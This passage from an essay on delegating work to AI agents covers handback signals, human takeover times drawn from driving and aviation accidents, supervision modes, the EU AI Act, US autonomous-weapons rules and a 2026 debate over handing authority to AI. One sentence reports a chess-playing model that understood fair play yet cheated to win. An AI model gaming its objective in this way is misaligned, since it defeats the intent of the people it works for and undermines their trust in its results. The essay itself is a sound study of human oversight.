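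Mission command therefore works well when the means have to change, but a revised goal still has to come from the commander, which requires working communications. It also relies on shared understanding, which the US Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) lists among its principles. Officers who have trained together can leave much unsaid. A language model may have been trained on the same manuals, but that doesn't show that it would interpret an incomplete order as the commander would.

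Armies check for misunderstandings with a *backbrief*, in which subordinates explain to the commander how they intend to carry out an order. An AI agent can give one too, but the chess-playing model described earlier recognised the difference between winning and winning fairly, and still cheated. The commander should therefore also set up test cases in which the order's wording and its purpose call for different actions, and watch what the agent does.

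### Which signals should trigger a handback

Handback means returning a delegated task, or one decision within it, to a person while the task is under way. Tomašev and colleagues list events that should make a system reconsider who does the work. These include outside events, such as a cancelled task, a more urgent one or a security alert, and problems with the delegate, such as slow progress, overspending, a failed check or no response. Arora and colleagues add stopping conditions set beforehand, including a maximum number of attempts and a deadline. For example, their hospital system stops if chart data are still missing after two hours.

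Most of these signals detect trouble with the machine or its surroundings. When a client quietly changes her mind, all of them can stay silent. The law firm would need to add others:

- She mentions an outcome that the specification doesn't cover, such as never having to meet the supplier again.
- Two of her instructions conflict, and she hasn't said which one stands.
- She stops asking about what she first called most important.
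- Someone who may not change the objective tries to change it.
- The next step is irreversible, and she hasn't confirmed her aim since the talks took a new direction.

When the goal changes, the agent can usually ask a question and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It needs to hand the whole task back if it can't get an answer, if the people entitled to answer disagree, or if asking well is the hard part of the task. It also needs instructions for when nobody is available to take over, which on a crisis line might be to keep the person talking and make no promises.

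### How long a person needs to take over

The best measurements come from driving simulators. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control on a motorway when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Gold and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, found that drivers given five seconds' warning acted sooner but less well than drivers given seven.

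Drivers also need time to drive properly after taking hold of the wheel. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers' steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to settle. Drivers did better when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had been looking away from the road.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how a late handback can be worse than none. An Uber test car was driving itself while its safety driver looked at a phone. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but kept changing how it classified her. When it recognised the emergency, it held back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard, partly because the driver was expected to step in if necessary. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact,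 too late for the driver to help.

More time doesn't help if people can't work out what has happened. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two surprised pilots to fly an aircraft that was still level. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the handback, killing all 228 people on board.

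A negotiator taking over from an AI system would need much longer than a driver, because she can't see the situation by looking up. An hour of talk at 150 words a minute comes to 9,000 words, which would take her 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A summary would be quicker, but if the AI has misunderstood what the father wants, its summary will probably contain the same mistake.

Suppose the AI would end the incident safely 80% of the time if it carried on. A person taking over would do so 90% of the time with ten minutes to catch up, but only 60% of the time with half a minute. If her chances improve steadily in between, handing over is worthwhile only when she has about seven minutes or more. These numbers are invented, and they don't account for the father having to start again with a stranger, which makes a late handback even less attractive.

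Designers can shorten the time she needs. She could listen from the start, or overlap with the AI for a few minutes before taking over. The AI could also tell her the father's exact last words, every promise it has made, what seems to have changed and how much time is left.

Evidence from hospitals suggests that a fixed format helps when one person hands work over to another. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014) studied nine hospitals that taught junior doctors a standard way to hand over patients, in which the receiving doctor finished by repeating the main points. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. The study compared the hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed.

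### Three ways to supervise

With *continuous supervision*, a person watches throughout and can step in at any moment. This works if she has enough to do to stay alert and enough time to act. It fails when the machine is nearly always right, because people are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more jumps after the first half hour. In the Tempe crash, the supervisor's attention had lapsed and the warning came too late.

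With *approval at set points*, the AI stops before certain steps and waits for a person to approve them. This suits the law firm's settlements because everyone knows beforehand that the dangerous step is sending a binding offer. It suits a siege less well, because the harm may come from twenty slightly impatient replies, none of which would have looked worth stopping. Approval also becomes a formality if the reviewer has said yes to the last 300 requests. Tomašev and colleagues think fixed checkpoints suit stable conditions, while uncertain conditions need people to step in as problems arise.

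With *full delegation inside limits*, the AI acts alone as long as it stays within its instructions. Insulin delivery works like this between meals, and so could patent renewals. This arrangement fails when the goal changes but no limit is broken. An AI renewing patents would keep paying fees for a client who has left the business the patents cover, and every check would pass. One of the limits should therefore be a date on which the AI has to ask the client again whether to keep renewing, even if nothing seems wrong.

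The number of agents also affects how long a case waits after being handed back. Suppose one lawyer supervises eight agents, each of which hands back a case twice an hour, and each case takes her three minutes. That is 48 minutes of work an hour, so she would be busy 80% of the time and most cases would have to wait. With two agents, she would be busy only 20% of the time. A firm that adds agents without adding lawyers can therefore cause delays even if the software stays the same.

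### Reasons to keep a person even when the goal is clear

Some reasons for involving a person would remain if the objective were perfectly clear and the AI never missed a change.

Accountability is one consideration, since people expect someone to answer for a death. But a named supervisor makes a system more accountable only if she has the time, information and power to change the result. Arora and colleagues cite research finding that human oversight often exists in the design but not in practice. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system over which she had little control.

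Consent is another reason to divide a task. The violinist with cancer may be happy for an AI system to read her scans and still want a doctor to talk with her about ending treatment. She is entitled to that preference even if the AI would handle the conversation equally well. A hospital short of doctors may have to weigh her wish against other patients' waiting times, but it can't dismiss her wish as a mistake about the AI's abilities.

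The third is the authority to revise the goal. An ambulance system might calculate that it would save more lives by responding more slowly to elderly people who have fallen. The calculation could be correct, but the decision to accept that trade belongs to the medical director and the public body above her. Their authority comes from their positions, which they can lose, and an AI system doesn't gain that authority by making better predictions.

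### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for problems, disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes classifying emergency calls and deciding which ones get help first, so it would cover an AI ambulance dispatcher. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

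Under the original Act, these duties were to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products regulated by other safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The dates may since have changed, so anyone planning around them will need the current text of the Act.

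The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive's 2023 version doesn't ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own, but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without having to control it manually.

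The directive also requires tests to show that a weapon can complete an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it has to break off or get further input from its operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

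These rules may soon change. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote on 12 June 2026 that a presidential memorandum had ordered an update to the procedures a week earlier, and he was concerned that a rapid revision could shorten testing or weaken human judgment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee's draft defence bill that would write the human judgment requirement into law. The bill would also require ways to intervene, manual control as a fallback and records of how a system chose its targets. It would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets.

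### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much decision-making people should eventually hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less if the cars prove safer than human drivers.

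Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang of Meta opposed any "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said people should have agency over the future. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, went further, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which Ball said that many people in the industry accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who takes that view.

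Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his view that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes handing government over to AI but thinks more autonomy is clearly desirable in many specific tasks, such as driving or designing a cancer drug. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that Amodei's earlier writing can reasonably be read as supporting a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

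Anonymous accounts are weak evidence of what any company's employees privately believe, and all the companies have products to sell. Readers can still judge the arguments separately from the people making them. The comparison with self-driving cars is strong for tasks where nearly everyone accepts the criterion for success, such as fewer deaths per mile. It is much weaker for government, where people disagree about what counts as a better decision, so no record of past results could show that an AI system should make those decisions.

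Amodei's line between tasks and government is useful, but a long series of delegated tasks can cross it. A city that lets AI dispatch its ambulances has delegated a task, but if it also lets AI decide which patients take priority, and nobody reviews those priorities, it has handed over a public decision. The council may keep the legal right to take that decision back, but if it dismissed its last dispatchers ten years ago, it would have to train new ones first.
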